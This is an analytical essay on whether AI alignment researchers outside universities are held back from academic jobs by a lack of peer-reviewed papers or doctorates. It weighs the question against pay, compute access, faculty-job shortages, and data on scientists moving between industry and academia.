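Pay can keep people out of universities even if their records are excellent. Cheng's *What's Another Year?* (2021) reconstructed the careers of 156,089 people with American research doctorates. It found that longer doctoral and postdoctoral training lets scientists stay in research-intensive academia, but they give up significant lifetime earnings. An alignment researcher with ten NeurIPS papers would face much the same sacrifice.

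Access to computing power matters most to people at AI companies. *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that industry produced 90% of notable AI models in 2024 and that companies have more computing power than even the top research universities. Someone whose experiments need a frontier model has a good reason to stay at a company. A researcher at a small non-profit may have no more computing power than a professor, and someone who works with pen and paper doesn't need much.

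The effect of a thin record is hard to separate from that of poor subject fit, because the topics that fit departments badly, such as agent foundations, also produce few refereed papers. If a researcher in agent foundations gets no interviews, the cause could be either the missing papers or the topic. To find out which, someone would have to look at how the few people who publish refereed work on agent foundations fare when they apply.

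A missing doctorate is easier to identify as a barrier, because employers usually state in the advert that they require one. In an advert for a computer science post in New York, listed on CS-PUI's *Continuum of teaching and research* with applications due in October 2025, candidates "must" have a PhD and "should" have a promising research agenda and a record of scholarship. A candidate might argue that an unusual record meets the second requirement, but one without a PhD cannot meet the first.

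**A shortage of faculty jobs** would keep many researchers out of universities whatever they published. CSET, a policy research center at Georgetown University, found in *AI Faculty Shortages* that American universities had not created enough faculty jobs to match students' growing interest in AI. Many PhD graduates still wanted academic careers, but the number entering academia each year had stayed fairly constant. According to Stanford HAI, the university's AI research and policy institute, tenure-track hires in North American computing departments peaked at 422 in 2019 and then dropped to 324.

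More recent figures are mixed. CRA's *Faculty Growth & Attrition* shows 6.6% fewer assistant professors of computing in 2025 than in 2024, though still 20.2% more than in 2020. The numbers of associate and full professors also fell, the first time in the period covered that every tenure-track rank shrank at once. In CRA's annual survey of computing departments, the *Taulbee Survey 2025*, 90% of respondents had lost at least one faculty member, but they expected assistant professor hiring to grow by roughly 11.5% the following year. They may hire fewer than planned if student numbers keep falling, since many depend on income from master's students.

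A scarcity of academic jobs can also make a thin peer-reviewed record more damaging. A department with 300 applicants for one job can insist on refereed papers, while a department that struggles to hire may accept someone with good preprints. So researchers who find jobs scarce could still be right that papers would have helped them.

One could test for lock-in by comparing alignment researchers whose first conference submission scored just above the acceptance threshold with those who scored just below it, and counting how many in each group applied to universities and received offers over the next few years. Chance partly decides which papers near the threshold get in, so this would be a better test than asking people why they stayed. ICLR publishes its reviews, including those of rejected papers, so much of the data already exists. Resubmission would blur the comparison, because many rejected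 papers are accepted elsewhere within a year. But if researchers just above the threshold moved to universities much more often, that would be far better evidence of lock-in than comments on forum posts.

### How often people return to universities

Without a success rate for alignment researchers, the nearest evidence covers scientists in general, nearly all with doctorates.

Chang, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Labor Force Transitions of U.S.-Trained Doctoral Scientists and Engineers*, followed people with American doctorates in science, engineering or health. Among those who had graduated between 2009 and 2013 and had jobs in 2015, 2017 and 2019, 49% worked in academia in 2015. By 2019, about 9% had moved out and about 5% had moved in. If both figures are shares of the whole group, as they appear to be, roughly one in ten of the people working outside academia in 2015 had entered it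 by 2019.

That is a fair amount of movement in four years. But Chang and colleagues counted anyone working at a four-year college, a medical school or a university-affiliated institute, so some of these people will have taken temporary research contracts.

The tenure track is also more open than its reputation suggests. Among about 9,000 people who earned American science and engineering doctorates between 2000 and 2008, 29% held tenure-track posts seven to nine years later. About a third of these people had moved into them from a non-academic job or an academic job off the tenure track.

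Norwegian researchers return to academia less often. Statistics Norway's *Researcher mobility in academia* tracked researchers with doctorates who were in academia in 2012 or 2015, and found that only around 11 to 18% of those who left had returned by 2023. For people who had gone to the private sector, the figure was 0.5 to 1%, but this may be a share of the whole cohort. If so, the rate among those who had gone to companies would be closer to one in ten, since only about 8% of each cohort worked in the private sector in 2023.

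The Danish Council for Research and Innovation Policy also found that senior researchers seldom moved between universities and companies, in Denmark or elsewhere.

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2024* found that 70.7% of new AI PhDs in 2022 went into industry and 20.0% into academia, whereas in 2011 the two shares were almost equal. In 2019, 13% of new AI faculty came from industry, and the report describes less movement in that direction since. Far more people work in industry than apply to leave it, and the 13% is a share of the people universities hired, so it doesn't measure an industry researcher's chance of getting a post.

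These low figures are weak support for the lock-in claim because most of the people they describe had the academic credentials that alignment researchers are supposed to lack. The Norwegians had doctorates and had already worked in academia. *The Privatization of AI Research(-ers)* (2021) examined 60,701 AI researchers, about 8% of whom had moved from academia to industry, and found that the movers had the highest publication totals and citation averages. If people like that rarely return, the reason is probably pay, preference or a shortage of university jobs. The same explanations would have to be ruled out before a low return rate among alignment researchers could be blamed on their publication records.

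### What a publication gap does

The evidence is better on what happens after someone returns. In *Mobility and Productivity of Research Scientists*, Fernández-Zubieta, Geuna and Lawson (2015) combined career histories from CVs with publication records for 171 British academics in chemistry, physics, computer science and engineering. Of these, 28 had moved between industry and academia.

Researchers who joined a university from industry published significantly less than their peers for the first two years. In the third year they published slightly more, but that difference was not statistically significant, and neither was the difference over the whole period. Citations followed a similar pattern, but none of the differences in citations was significant.

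The team tried to make sure they weren't simply comparing naturally productive people with less productive ones. They controlled for how much each person had published before entering the sample, and for a stock of later papers that lost 10% of its value each year:

stock this year = papers last year + 0.9 × stock last year

At a loss of 10% a year, someone with a stock of ten who publishes nothing for three years has about 7.3 left. At 30%, another rate the team tried, 3.4 would remain. In the main models, academics with a larger stock published more new papers, so a long gap goes with lower output later, even if the move itself does no lasting damage.

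This is mildly encouraging for someone returning from a non-profit, and suggests that committees may overrate the danger of a gap. But everyone in the sample was an active academic in 2005 and had won a public research grant a few years earlier. The sample therefore leaves out people who came from industry, failed to publish and left, as well as anyone universities refused to hire. It also included so few people who moved between sectors that the study could have missed a fairly large difference.

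The two weak years matter in themselves because they use up much of the time an American assistant professor has before the tenure decision.

### Which researchers are most likely to be stuck

A thin peer-reviewed record is unlikely to lock in an empirical researcher who has a doctorate and some good preprints. She could turn her preprints into peer-reviewed papers during a postdoc, with less work than someone starting from forum posts would need. If she never applies to a university, the more likely reasons are that she prefers working at a non-profit or doesn't want a pay cut.

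She could still wait too long to submit her work. The longer an empirical result stays a preprint, the more work it takes to turn it into a peer-reviewed paper. An evaluation of a 2024 model may need repeating on several newer ones before a conference will accept it, and by then other people may have published something similar. A researcher who thinks they might want a university job in five years would do well to submit one paper a year now, even if their non-profit doesn't care about peer review.

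The researcher most plausibly locked in is a conceptual researcher who has a doctorate but has published only forum posts. The posts may depend on ideas that only the forum discusses, so a paper has to explain them from the beginning and connect them to literature the author may never have read. Fewer venues want such a paper, and turning the posts into refereed papers may not raise the chance of a job much. If it raised the chance from 0.1 to 0.3 in the model, the search would be worth 0.3 × 30 − 6 = 3, so writing the papers wouldn't be worthwhile if the effort exceeded 3. The topic would then be part of the problem, since the search would be barely worthwhile even if the papers took no effort.

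How easily a researcher can return to a university depends a lot on the field of their doctorate. A philosopher who writes about agency can go back to philosophy, where former colleagues may still recommend them. A physicist who has moved into the same subject has no obvious department to return to, because physicists won't recognize the work as physics and computer scientists will want experiments or theorems.

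Refereed papers alone wouldn't free researchers without a doctorate. The best post they could realistically get by leaving is usually a PhD place or a research assistant's job, so their decision depends mainly on whether several years on a stipend are worth it. Someone who wants a PhD and can get a place isn't locked in, even if a professorship is a decade away.

A thin peer-reviewed record can still hurt applicants at admission. Manheim thought that early-career researchers find it hard to be taken seriously without a more legible record. For someone whose recent work is all on a forum, a doctorate is evidence of ability. Applicants with neither a doctorate nor peer-reviewed papers need other evidence, and the most persuasive is probably a letter from a professor about a project they did together.

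Empirical researchers without a doctorate can often get such a letter by working as a research assistant. Someone who writes conceptual posts alone has less to offer a professor hiring on a grant, and may know no academics. To enter a university, they may need to work on a professor's questions for a while before returning to their own.

An AI company may hire any of these people, and they would then no longer depend on the independent ecosystem and its funders. But the job won't give them a doctorate, and the company may not let them publish enough to improve their chances at a university.
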